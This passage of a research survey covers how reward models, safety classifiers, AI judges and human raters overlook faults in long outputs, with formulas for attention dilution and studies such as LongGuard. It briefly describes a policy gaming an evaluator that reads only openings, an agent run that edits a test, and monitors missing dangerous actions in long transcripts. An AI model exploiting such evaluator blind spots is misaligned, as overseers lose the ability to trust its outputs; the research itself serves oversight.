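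In the RewardBench tests, Qi and colleagues trained reward models on cut answers but had them score complete ones, so the results don't show that a reward model can judge without seeing endings. They suggest that it can learn what good answers look like from the first half and then apply this to whole texts. An evaluator is at a greater disadvantage when its input is cut during judging. Xu and colleagues tested this directly, and the cut removed between a quarter and nine-tenths of the benefit of selection, depending on the models.

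Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well an evaluator catches rare faults. If 2% of answers contain a serious fault in the second half, an evaluator that reads only the first half could miss every one and lose only two percentage points of accuracy, which would hardly stand out in the RewardBench results above. Missing a wrong dose at the end of medical advice matters much more than missing a dull final paragraph.

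Training on the evaluator's verdicts may weaken the link between the quality of an output's opening and the quality of its ending. In existing data, a careful opening tends to precede a careful ending because the same writer produced both and had no reason to treat them differently. If only the opening is rewarded, training directly improves only the opening. A policy could then produce excellent openings with endings that are no better than before, or worse, and an evaluator that reads only openings would not detect this.

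Even ordinary preference training changes openings the most. Qi and colleagues compared a policy before and after DPO and found that the two versions differed most in their choice of early tokens, and less as the answer went on. Taking the opening from the trained version and the rest from the original gave more reward for a given amount of change to the model than blending the two throughout. The experiment scored whole answers, so it does not test what a policy learns from an evaluator that sees only openings. It does suggest that, in many current models, preference training has changed the endings of answers less than the openings.

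### Answers cut off during generation

Capping generation gives the policy a different incentive from cutting off the evaluator's input. If the evaluator sees only the first 412 tokens, nothing the policy writes after them can lower its score. When generation is capped, an unfinished attempt typically scores zero, so the policy can lose the whole reward by writing too much.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes a recipe for training reasoning models. The recipe samples 16 attempts at each problem and caps each at 32,768 tokens. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes attempts more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a group with eight correct attempts, four wrong ones and four that hit the cap averages 0.5. Training then discourages the unfinished attempts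 in the same way as the wrong ones, even if the unfinished ones were about to reach the right answer.

The policy learns from this to finish sooner. That is useful if the extra tokens were repetition, but harmful if they were steps or checks the problem needed. When all 16 attempts hit the cap, every score equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from that problem. This is most likely with problems that need the longest reasoning, so a low cap can effectively remove the hardest problems from training.

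DAPO, a training method from ByteDance, makes the penalty more gradual. TRL offers the penalty as a ready-made function. For a maximum length M and a buffer of C tokens before it, an answer of n tokens receives an additional reward of

- 0 if n ≤ M − C,
- (M − C − n)/C if M − C < n ≤ M,
- −1 if n > M.

With a maximum of 20,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, the penalty starts after 16,000 tokens and reaches −0.5 at 18,000 and −1 at 20,000. This gives the policy a reason to shorten its answers before it reaches the maximum. The penalty depends only on length, so an answer of 19,000 tokens loses 0.75 whether it is correct or wrong, even if it needed to be that long.

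Developers can also leave unfinished attempts out of the update, so that training does not punish reasoning that might have succeeded. The pseudonymous blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, criticises DAPO for proposing this. Nobody filters out overlong outputs after release, so users will receive them, yet training has not directly discouraged them. The objection is stronger for a policy that runs over because it repeats itself than for one that needs more room than the cap allows. Neither a zero score nor exclusion distinguishes the two, so a developer would have to read some of the unfinished attempts to find out which is more common.

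## Models that receive a long output and overlook parts of it

An evaluator can receive a whole output and still miss a fault in it. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 errors planted in scientific papers, no leading model tested found more than 39.1% of the errors, even when allowed to name ten suspect passages per paper. Some of these misses may come from a lack of skill rather than inattention. To test whether the surrounding text causes the misses, researchers take a fault that a model can recognise in a short text and vary what surrounds it.

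### Position, dilution and length

A position effect is a change in accuracy when the same fault moves to another place in a text of the same length. Dilution is the loss of sensitivity to a fault as its share of the text shrinks. A pure length effect is a loss of sensitivity as the text grows while the fault's share stays constant. Adding harmless paragraphs to a faulty answer changes both the length and the fault's share, and often its position, so a test that does only this cannot show which change lowered accuracy.

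In the best-known position effect, "lost in the middle", models that answer a question from a set of documents tend to do worse when the relevant document is in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested this with 20 documents per question. In English, moving the relevant document changed accuracy by up to 6.8 points for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, but by only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. The effect also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long-document reading, accuracy on word-level and paragraph-level tasks was lowest when the answer was in the middle, but most models filled in a missing sentence most accurately when it was in the middle.

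Two other studies separate the effect of position from the effect of the amount of text. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalysed data from the original "lost in the middle" experiment and found that accuracy hardly changed as the set grew from 10 to 30 documents when the relevant document came first. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) found no "lost in the middle" effect in prompts of only 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, where the share of relevant items mattered more than their position.

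Most of these tests specify what the model should look for. A judge often has only a general instruction to find faults, so GPT-5.2's small gap is weak evidence about how it would judge a long report.

### Errors planted in long answers

Huang and colleagues built 7,200 pairs of answers to test reward models. They took 100 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 answer each one at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of an answer, and a similar statement that was correct or harmless at the same place in a second copy. The reward model had to prefer the second copy. Because both copies contain an insertion, a model cannot succeed just by noticing that a sentence looks out of place.

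Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which gives a written verdict, and an 8B reward model from Skywork, which outputs a numerical score. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally less accurate on longer ones. It missed more errors in the middle than near either end. The Skywork model's accuracy varied less with length, but it did best on errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is due to its training. The two texts in a training pair begin with the same prompt and differ only afterwards, so the model may learn to focus on the later part. Another possible cause is that such models compute the score at the last token.

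The test probably doesn't separate dilution from length, because each answer seems to have contained only one error. Huang and colleagues give a formula of one insertion per 1,000 tokens, which would hold the error's share of the text constant if each answer received all of its insertions at once. But the total of 7,200 pairs suggests one error per pair. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has one possible place for an error and an answer of 8,000 tokens has eight, there are 36 combinations of length and place, and 100 instructions with two kinds of error bring the total to 7,200. In that case, the error's share of the text fell eightfold as the answers grew.

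Training on long texts seems to matter too. Huang and colleagues sorted preference pairs into four groups by length and trained both kinds of reward model on each group. Models that output a number performed about equally well whichever group they were trained on, while models that give verdicts in words tended to be more accurate after training on longer texts. *LongRM* (2025) also found that models that give verdicts in words, both open and closed, became less accurate as the context grew.

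### Harmful passages among harmless text

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) set out to separate dilution from length. They tested 13 safety classifiers, which are models that label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe, and ran two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, making 15 classifiers in total. They took short labelled examples from 17 safety benchmarks and padded each with Wikipedia text to one of eight lengths between 256 and 32,768 words. They placed the example at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. A classifier should flag the text only if the example is unsafe.

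The averages below count each of the 13 models once, in its strict setting where it has two.

| | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts flagged, average | 76.0% | 63.7% | 44.9% | 32.6% | 25.1% |
| Safe texts passed, average | 85.7% | 86.5% | 84.6% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| Unsafe texts flagged by GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
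| Unsafe texts flagged by LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| Unsafe texts flagged by WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Unsafe recall fell by two-thirds, while the share of safe texts passed barely changed. Balanced accuracy therefore fell from 81% to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the unsafe passage was in the text at every length. Most of this drop reflects a failure to use information the models had received, but some of it comes from invalid replies. At 32,768 words, about 40% of WildGuard's replies and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's were not valid verdicts, and Chen, Wu and Hu counted these as errors.

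To measure the effect of length alone, they filled the text with copies of the unsafe example instead of Wikipedia, so no harmless text diluted it. Recall still fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, but this 18-point loss was much smaller than the 51-point loss with harmless filler. The smaller loss may partly reflect limits on how much the models can read, since 32,768 words is about 44,000 tokens.

Chen, Wu and Hu attribute the 33-point difference to dilution. That is the most natural reading, but the control also removes position effects, because unsafe text appears throughout the input. The control also includes no safe texts, so a classifier that flagged anything long and repetitive would appear to have kept its sensitivity.

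A second comparison supports dilution. The classifiers flagged 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe answers when the unsafe example made up at least half of the text, but 31.7% and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. In the invoicing run, the three steps that weaken the test make up 0.3% of the steps.

Position mattered more in longer texts. For prompts, the advantage of the start and end over the middle grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. For answers, it grew from 0.1 to 17.9. The classifiers did best when the unsafe passage was at the start of an answer, whereas Skywork's reward model did best when it was near the end. A developer therefore can't assume that every evaluator overlooks the same part of an answer.

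The decline also occurred with filler other than Wikipedia text. In a smaller test with six classifiers, unsafe recall fell from 68.7% to 27.3% with ordinary chat conversations and from 83.7% to 49.0% with computer code.

### From attention to verdict

Dilution has a plausible cause in the way language models read. A model contains many attention heads. For each token it processes, a head assigns a weight to every token it can see, and the weights add up to 1. The head first computes a score zᵢ for each token i and then converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

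aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose that a fault takes up k of the n tokens in a text, and that each of its tokens scores Δ higher than every other token. The head's total weight on the fault is then

A = k·exp(Δ) / [k·exp(Δ) + n − k].

With k = 50 and Δ = 3, A is 69% in a text of 500 tokens and 2% in a text of 50,000. The fault's tokens score just as far above the others in the longer text, but there are many more other tokens. To keep A at one half between those lengths, Δ would have to rise from 2.2 to 6.9. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the advantage needed to hold a fixed share of attention grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that the scores in a standard model are bounded above and below, so the weight on any single token must approach zero as the text grows. Neither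 result gives the length at which a real model starts to miss faults. If the fault repeats throughout the text, k grows with n and the fault's share of attention does not fall, which matches the logic of the repeated-example control.

Chen, Wu and Hu looked for this effect in six of the classifiers by measuring attention at the last token before the verdict. As the text grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words, average attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of only 3.0 to 5.1. The classifiers therefore still gave the passage much more attention than its share of the text, but not enough to keep detecting it. With the repeated example, attention to unsafe text rose slightly.

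The next step is the decision margin, the classifier's score for the word meaning "unsafe" minus its score for the word meaning "safe". A positive margin produces an unsafe verdict. As the amount of harmless filler grew, the average margin shrank in all six models, and in several the margins for many unsafe texts fell below zero. The average margin did not shrink systematically with the repeated example.

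Chen, Wu and Hu tested whether attention, margin and recall move together for reasons other than length. After adjusting for length, they found correlations of 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The 48 data points cover only six models at eight lengths each, so the evidence is weaker than 48 independent points would provide. Chen, Wu and Hu describe the result as consistent with the proposed chain, not as proof of cause. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) likewise found that, as the context grew, general language models' accuracy fell along with their attention to the relevant text.

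Changing what the classifiers see gives better evidence of cause. In texts of 8,192 words or more, the six classifiers flagged 47.8% of the unsafe texts. When Chen, Wu and Hu hid everything except the unsafe passage and the standard instructions, the classifiers flagged 70.2%. When they replaced the unsafe passage with an equal amount of harmless filler, the classifiers still flagged 24.0%, so some of their correct verdicts on the full texts may have been lucky guesses.

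They also multiplied attention to the unsafe passage by eight in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured such passages. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads changed it by no more than 0.3, so attention in the selected heads affects the verdict. Hiding the filler raised recall more than three times as much, so weak attention in those heads may be only part of the problem.

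### Splitting the text to reverse dilution

If a fault is hard to notice because it is a small share of the text, showing the classifier less text at a time should help. Chen, Wu and Hu cut each text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, ran the classifier on each piece, and flagged the text if any piece looked unsafe. Their full method chooses the piece length based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or an answer. It also flags the text if the classifier found it unsafe when run on the whole text.

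The average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 64.9 to 82.0 across six classifiers. At 32,768 words, it rose from 40.2 to 79.4. The gains were largest for the classifiers that handled long text worst. Across five sets of tests, two Nemotron models gained about 40 points on average, Qwen3Guard gained less than two, and PolyGuard gained nothing.

Splitting also raised the false alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, because each piece gives the classifier another chance to be wrong. If each of N safe pieces has an independent probability f of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

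1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

With f = 1%, this is 47% for 64 pieces and over 99% for 512. In the experiment, the false alarm rate at 32,768 words was 34.9% with 64 pieces and 75.5% with 512. The rates on real documents could be higher, because Chen, Wu and Hu removed every filler passage that any of several safety classifiers flagged, and ordinary text is not filtered this way.

An alternative is to sharpen attention in the selective heads by dividing their scores by a number τ below 1. In the earlier example, τ = 0.5 doubles Δ from 3 to 6 and raises the weight on the fault in the text of 50,000 tokens from 2% to 29%. Sharpening raised F1 to 76.4, less than splitting did, but increased false alarms only to 21.9%. Sharpening requires access to the model's internals, whereas anyone who can query a classifier can split its input. Some translation evaluators similarly judge one sentence at a time. Splitting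 takes more computing, with almost three times as many tokens to process for the longest texts, and can only find faults that are recognisable within a single piece.

### Longer outputs that are no harder to judge

The decline is less consistent when judges assess whole documents. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which combines six collections of outputs with human verdicts. The outputs average 9,250 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long solutions and medical reviews. The researchers divided each collection into four equal groups by length and measured how often four AI judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) agreed with the human verdicts.

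Accuracy generally fell with length in one collection of research reports, the surveys and the solutions. In another collection of research reports, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer creative writing, and the judges showed no common trend on the medical reviews. Chen, Dong and colleagues conclude that the results do not support a general rule that longer outputs are harder to judge.

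This is good evidence against such a rule, but weak evidence for or against dilution, because the four groups contain different documents. For example, one of the four sources of surveys was a simple program whose texts averaged 2,156 tokens, while the others averaged 23,000 to 47,000. Most of the shorter pairs therefore include a survey by the simple program, which may be easy to recognise as worse. If so, accuracy would fall with length even if the judges read every text equally well.

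Average accuracy on the medical reviews was 49.8% across all the models and instructions that Chen, Dong and colleagues tried, so it had almost no room to fall. When the researchers swapped the order of the two reviews, between 21% and 56% of the preferences contradicted each other, depending on the judge. This is a different kind of position effect, in which the judge favours a text because it comes first or second.

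*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find errors planted in Chinese financial documents. The F1 score fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,000 words. The long documents were also of different kinds, such as prospectuses instead of research notes, so they may have been harder for reasons other than length.

### What could reconcile the results

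The most likely explanation is that the judges had different tasks. A classifier in *LongGuard* had to find one bad passage, while a judge in LongJudgeBench usually had to assess qualities of a whole document, such as style or organisation. A simple model shows how length can have opposite effects on these two tasks. Suppose an evaluator scores each of n paragraphs and averages the scores, and each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The average then has a standard error of σ/√n.

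- If one paragraph is worse by d, the average falls by d/n, which is d/(σ√n) standard errors. The fault gets harder to detect as the text grows.
- If every paragraph is worse by d, the average falls by d, which is d√n/σ standard errors. The weakness gets easier to detect.

For a single fault with d = 2σ, the signal falls from 1 standard error in a text of four paragraphs to 0.2 in a text of 100 paragraphs. For a general weakness with d = 0.2σ, the signal rises from 0.4 to 2 standard errors over the same range. Real judges do more than average their impressions, and none of these studies fits an averaging model to them. Still, the model shows that as outputs get longer, a judge could become more reliable about overall quality but less reliable about isolated faults.

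Judges of long documents also sometimes overlook missing content rather than a hidden fault. In one LongJudgeBench case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The judge seems to have rewarded the report's broad coverage and missed that it barely answered the main question.

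How precisely the task identifies the relevant text may also matter. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) gave models specific questions about facts scattered through up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated prose. Removing three-quarters of the text while keeping the facts raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.20 to 0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.33 to 0.43. It barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 (0.73) and GPT-5.5 (0.93 to 0.95). GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, but Opus 4.7 had plenty, so the unrelated prose was probably not what limited its score. A judge looking for an unspecified fault has no such question to guide its attention.

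The models differ too. The safety classifiers in *LongGuard* have between 4 and 20 billion parameters, and developers train and test such models almost entirely on short texts. Dilution may be weaker in larger models and in models that reason before answering. In multiple-choice tests, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive to the order of the options when it reasoned at length first. But in *LongGuard*, the unsafe recall of GuardReasoner-8B, a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning, still fell from 88.4% to 44.5%.

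The evidence on newer judges is limited. *Classifier context rot* found that leading models from earlier in 2026, acting as monitors of coding agents, also missed dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts. Arjmandi's more encouraging results are for retrieval rather than judging. None of these studies tested a leading model of late 2026, so they don't show how often such a judge would overlook a single fault in a long answer.

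## Human raters with limited reading time

People overlook faults partly because reading takes time. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) analysed 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a rater needs 84 minutes to read a 20,000-word report once, before checking anything in it. The invoicing run is two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, and would take about 105 hours to read, probably longer because much of it is code.

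### Time and pay per item

Few annotation projects pay raters for enough time to read long outputs carefully. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score the quality of two outputs and £0.60 to check two outputs for errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that workers typically spent less than 83 seconds scoring a pair and less than 166 seconds checking one. An average reader reads about 330 words in 83 seconds. For the error check, workers had to look for at least seven kinds of fault and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

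Other projects pay similar amounts. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, which take 13 to 15 minutes to read at Brysbaert's speed. *LFQA-E* (2024), a test of methods for evaluating long answers, paid $2 for four to six comparisons.

Expert raters get more time. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts to rank sets of three research reports written by AI systems, and each set took 45 to 50 minutes. When the experts also had to flag irrelevant passages, rate coverage and check citations, each set took 90 minutes, even though they checked only five to eight claims per report. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour per comparison.

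Checking every claim in a long report would take many hours. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) asked annotators whether individual clauses in summaries of short stories were faithful to the story. The annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause. If a clause has about ten words, a 20,000-word report has about 2,000 clauses, and checking them all at that rate would take about 23 hours.

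### What raters skip

Raters skip parts of even short answers. De Langis and colleagues blurred 1,000 pairs of chat answers, so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them, and recorded how three raters read each pair. The answers averaged about 135 words. Raters rarely skipped words near the beginning but skipped more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people and also found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected answers.

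Agreement between de Langis and colleagues' raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs who agreed had read 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. The researchers conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality. However, agreement is weak evidence for that, because two raters who both skip a faulty ending can easily agree. The blurring may also have increased skipping, since some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

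Developers who review code also pay less attention to what comes last. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed a change to five files of about 50 lines each. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half of the developers. One bug was a condition that failed to cover a case. When its file came first, 34 of 56 developers found it, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last. The other bug was a missing "break" statement, which 26 of 50 found when its file came first and 24 of 56 when it came last, a difference small enough to be chance. Thirty developers found neither bug. Most said that position had not affected their results.

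The pattern is weaker in records of real reviews. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 proposed changes from 182 projects. Each extra file in a change lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files lowered them by about 60%. The share of files involved in later bug fixes rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for files listed thirtieth. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, perhaps because reviewers comment most on difficult code.

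### Tone, length and citations

A confident tone can make raters less likely to notice errors. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and had crowdworkers mark outputs that contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample themselves. After excluding refusals, they found these rates:

| Tone requested | Outputs marked by crowdworkers | Outputs marked by the researchers |
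|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers caught at most about 57% of the faulty outputs in the cautious group, 21% in the group with no requested tone and 9% in the assertive group, assuming every error they marked was real. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only some of the outputs and may have been biased by knowing what they were testing. General carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because in a related test crowdworkers gave the lower score to an answer written for a different prompt over 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well with each other about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but this can happen even when most of them overlook the same errors.

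*Style Over Substance* (2023) found that crowdworkers judged short answers with several major factual errors to be almost as accurate as correct short answers. The flawed answers were rated 955 for accuracy and the correct ones 963, on a scale like the one used in chess. Experts were better at spotting the errors.

Raters may also treat length and citations as signs of quality. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes by users comparing chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. In a sample of 800 conversations, citations irrelevant to the claim predicted votes almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.273) as citations that supported it (0.285). These correlations do not prove that the citations themselves influenced the votes.

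Researchers who judge answers in their own field seem to be more careful. In *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, they were more likely to prefer answers with supporting citations and less likely to prefer answers with irrelevant ones. Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) and found that the researchers preferred fewer citations overall and had no significant preference for longer answers. But in *Style Over Substance*, the experts favoured longer answers more strongly than the crowdworkers did.

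### Judging part of a text

Developers can reduce raters' work by asking them to judge only a sample of each text. Krishna and colleagues tested this on 120 summaries of stories and biomedical papers, most of them about 200 words long. Three annotators judged every clause, and a summary's score was the share of clauses judged faithful to the source. The researchers then recalculated the scores from random subsets of these judgements.

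Scores based on half of the clauses had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, about 89% to 94% of pairs of summaries therefore kept their order. The standard deviation across annotators rose by 30% to 40%. For the biomedical summaries, annotators who judged 30% of the clauses or fewer varied more than annotators who gave each summary a single overall rating.

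The test favours partial annotation in several ways. The partial scores reuse half of the judgements in the full scores, so the two are bound to be similar. The annotators had read the whole summary, which a rater given only half of it would not have. The sample was random, whereas raters who skim tend to skip the end.

Krishna and colleagues warn that partial annotation may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, though the systems they tested made many errors. Consider a report with 1,000 claims, of which 200 contain minor errors and one gives a dangerous dose of a drug. A rater who checks 50 random claims will estimate the error rate at about 20%, with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell this report from one in which half the claims are wrong. However, the rater has only a 5% chance of checking the claim about the dose. Missing it changes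 the estimated error rate very little, so several raters could agree closely about the report's average quality and all miss its most serious error.

Agreement about averages can also hide disagreement about individual reports. Hwang and colleagues compared an AI judge's scores with experts' rankings. The correlation was 0.40 for the average performance of six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Without one system that the experts and the judge consistently disagreed about, the correlation for average performance was 0.70. The experts agreed with each other in 55% of comparisons when a tie counted as a separate verdict.

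### How raters' omissions reach the reward model

A reward model can read every word of an answer and still inherit the omissions of the people who labelled its training data. Training fits its scores to how often raters prefer one answer to another. If two answers, y₁ and y₂, differ only in a part that no rater reads, raters have no reason to prefer either, so they choose each half the time. The scores that fit these choices are equal:

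r(x, y₁) = r(x, y₂).

The difference appears in the reward model's input but doesn't affect the labels. A longer context window lets the model process more of each answer, but the labels stay the same.

Usually some raters do notice a fault. Suppose that two answers are identical except for one fault, and that a share q of raters notice it. Those who notice choose the clean answer 95% of the time, and the rest choose at random. The clean answer then wins with probability

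P = 0.95q + 0.5(1 − q),

and the reward model learns a penalty of ln[P/(1 − P)], the difference in scores that the logistic function maps to P. If every rater notices, the penalty is 2.94. If only 10% do, the clean answer wins 54.5% of the time and the penalty is 0.18. Now suppose that raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 58% of the time. That gives extra length a reward of 0.32, so if the two effects add up, the model will score a longer answer with the fault above a shorter one without it.

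A reward model that can detect the fault can still be more consistent than its raters, because it can apply the small penalty every time, whereas nine in ten raters apply none. But it cannot learn from these labels that the penalty should be 16 times larger.

Reward models share some of raters' known preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies in which models trained or prompted to imitate human judgements favour longer answers. But Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges, and the one trained as a reward model had a negligible preference for length. Developers can correct for length because they can measure it, but it is harder to correct for a fault that nobody noticed.

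De Langis and colleagues suggest that records of which words raters skipped could help filter out unimportant words when training preference models. This would be risky if raters skipped those words to save time, because the filter would remove the text most likely to contain faults they missed.

### Whether more raters solve the problem

One might expect such errors to average out over many raters. Let q again be the share of raters who notice a fault, and suppose for simplicity that they always choose the clean answer. Let b be the probability that a rater who misses the fault chooses the clean answer anyway. A single rater is then right with probability

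p = q + (1 − q)b.

If raters judge independently and p is above one half, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of raters grows. With q = 0.3 and b = 0.5, p is 0.65, so a majority of five raters is right 76% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 94%. The objection therefore holds when different raters miss the fault at random and have no other reason to prefer the faulty answer.

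Adding raters doesn't help if they all skip the ending that contains the fault, because each then has only a 50% chance of choosing the better answer. If the faulty answer also sounds more confident, raters who miss the fault may choose correctly less than half the time, and adding raters can then make the result worse. Suppose each rater has a 20% chance of seeing the fault and choosing correctly, and those who miss it choose correctly 30% of the time. Each rater is then right 44% of the time, so a majority vote of five raters is right 39% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 only 27%. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, points out that annotators can all agree and still be wrong.

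How developers combine raters' verdicts also affects which errors are caught. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on scientific publishing, describes a study in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers, and reviewers found, on average, about three per paper or slightly fewer. If each reviewer independently had a one-in-three chance of finding any given error, at least one of five reviewers would find it 87% of the time, but a majority would find it only 21% of the time. If every reviewer found the same three errors, five reviewers would find no more errors than one reviewer would. Hosking and colleagues combined crowdworkers' marks by taking the most common answer, so a minority of crowdworkers may have noticed some of the errors missing from the results.

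Real raters seem to miss some parts individually and others as a group. In the mouse-tracking study, any two raters focused on mostly different words, which suggests that many omissions were individual, but raters as a group still skipped more towards the end. Developers can make omissions less alike by giving raters different parts to judge. Krishna and colleagues found in early tests that partial scores were more accurate when each annotator judged a different random sample of clauses than when all of them judged the same sample. In code review, showing each reviewer the files in a different order could similarly prevent the same file from always coming last.

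## Judging in pieces and judging from summaries

If a judge cannot read a long output well in one pass, a developer can divide the work. In chunked judging, the judge reads one piece of the output at a time and a program combines the verdicts. In summary-based judging, a model condenses the output and the judge reads the summary. Both methods can handle outputs longer than the judge's context window, and splitting also counters dilution, as the gain in *LongGuard* showed. But in its basic form, neither method lets any judge read the whole output as the policy wrote it.

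### Where to cut and what to carry over

The simplest rule cuts after a fixed number of tokens, which can separate a table from its heading or a command from its result. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, proposes a more careful rule for agents' runs. It sets a minimum and a maximum chunk length and cuts at the first safe point after the minimum. A point is safe if a tool has just returned its result or the user has just given a new instruction. If no safe point comes before the maximum, the cut is made at the maximum. In the invoicing run, this rule would normally keep the edit to the test with the tool's response. It could still separate the edit from the failed calculation just before it that explains why the agent made it.

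A chunk may also depend on text outside it, so the judge usually needs some context. The developer can supply the user's request, a summary of the preceding chunks or the whole document. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) had models rate novels chapter by chapter, giving them the book's title, genre and premise, the current chapter, and a plot summary of the earlier ones. More context makes each verdict better informed, but it takes more compute and brings back some of the dilution that splitting was meant to remove.

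### Combining the verdicts

Suppose a judge scores a report in 50 chunks, each out of 10. It gives a 1 to a chunk with a serious fault and a 9 to each of the others. The mean is 8.84, so the fault lowers the report's score by only 0.16 points. Taking the lowest score instead gives the report a 1. Counting faults also keeps the fault from being diluted by the report's length, but longer outputs tend to contain more faults, so they look worse than short ones of the same quality. Dividing the count by the length corrects this, but the result is an average again, and a single serious fault in a long report has little effect on it.

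The mean suits general quality, and the lowest score suits rare, serious faults. With the lowest score, however, false alarms accumulate over the chunks, as they did in *LongGuard*. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of clean chunks, its errors are independent and one flag is enough, the share of clean 50-chunk outputs that it flags is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

To bring this down to 5%, the judge would have to flag only about 0.1% of clean chunks.

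Requiring two flags lowers the false alarm rate to 26%, but an output with one faulty chunk then passes unless the judge also flags a clean chunk by mistake. If the judge recognises the faulty chunk 90% of the time, recall falls from 96% to 59%. Balanced accuracy is 66% under either rule. It is probably better to have a person or a more expensive judge reread the flagged chunks with their surroundings. This adds little work, because a clean output of 50 chunks gets one false flag on average.

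Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If an unusual writing style triggers many of the false alarms, they will cluster in a few outputs, and the judge will flag fewer than 64% of clean outputs.

### A report that contradicts itself

Suppose a town asks for a report on its water supply. Chapter 2 cites a national forecast that the population will fall by 10%, and concludes that the existing reservoir is large enough. Chapter 9 cites a regional forecast of 15% growth and recommends building a second reservoir. Each chapter quotes its source correctly and reasons well from it, but their conclusions contradict each other.

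If a judge reads the two chapters separately, both get good scores. So does the report, whether the program takes the mean, the lowest score or a count of faults. The judge reads every word but never sees both chapters at once.

For the mean, one can show that this is unavoidable. Let a₂ and a₉ be versions of the two chapters that assume decline, and b₂ and b₉ versions that assume growth. If s is the score of a chapter read alone, then

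[s(a₂) + s(a₉)] + [s(b₂) + s(b₉)] = [s(a₂) + s(b₉)] + [s(b₂) + s(a₉)].

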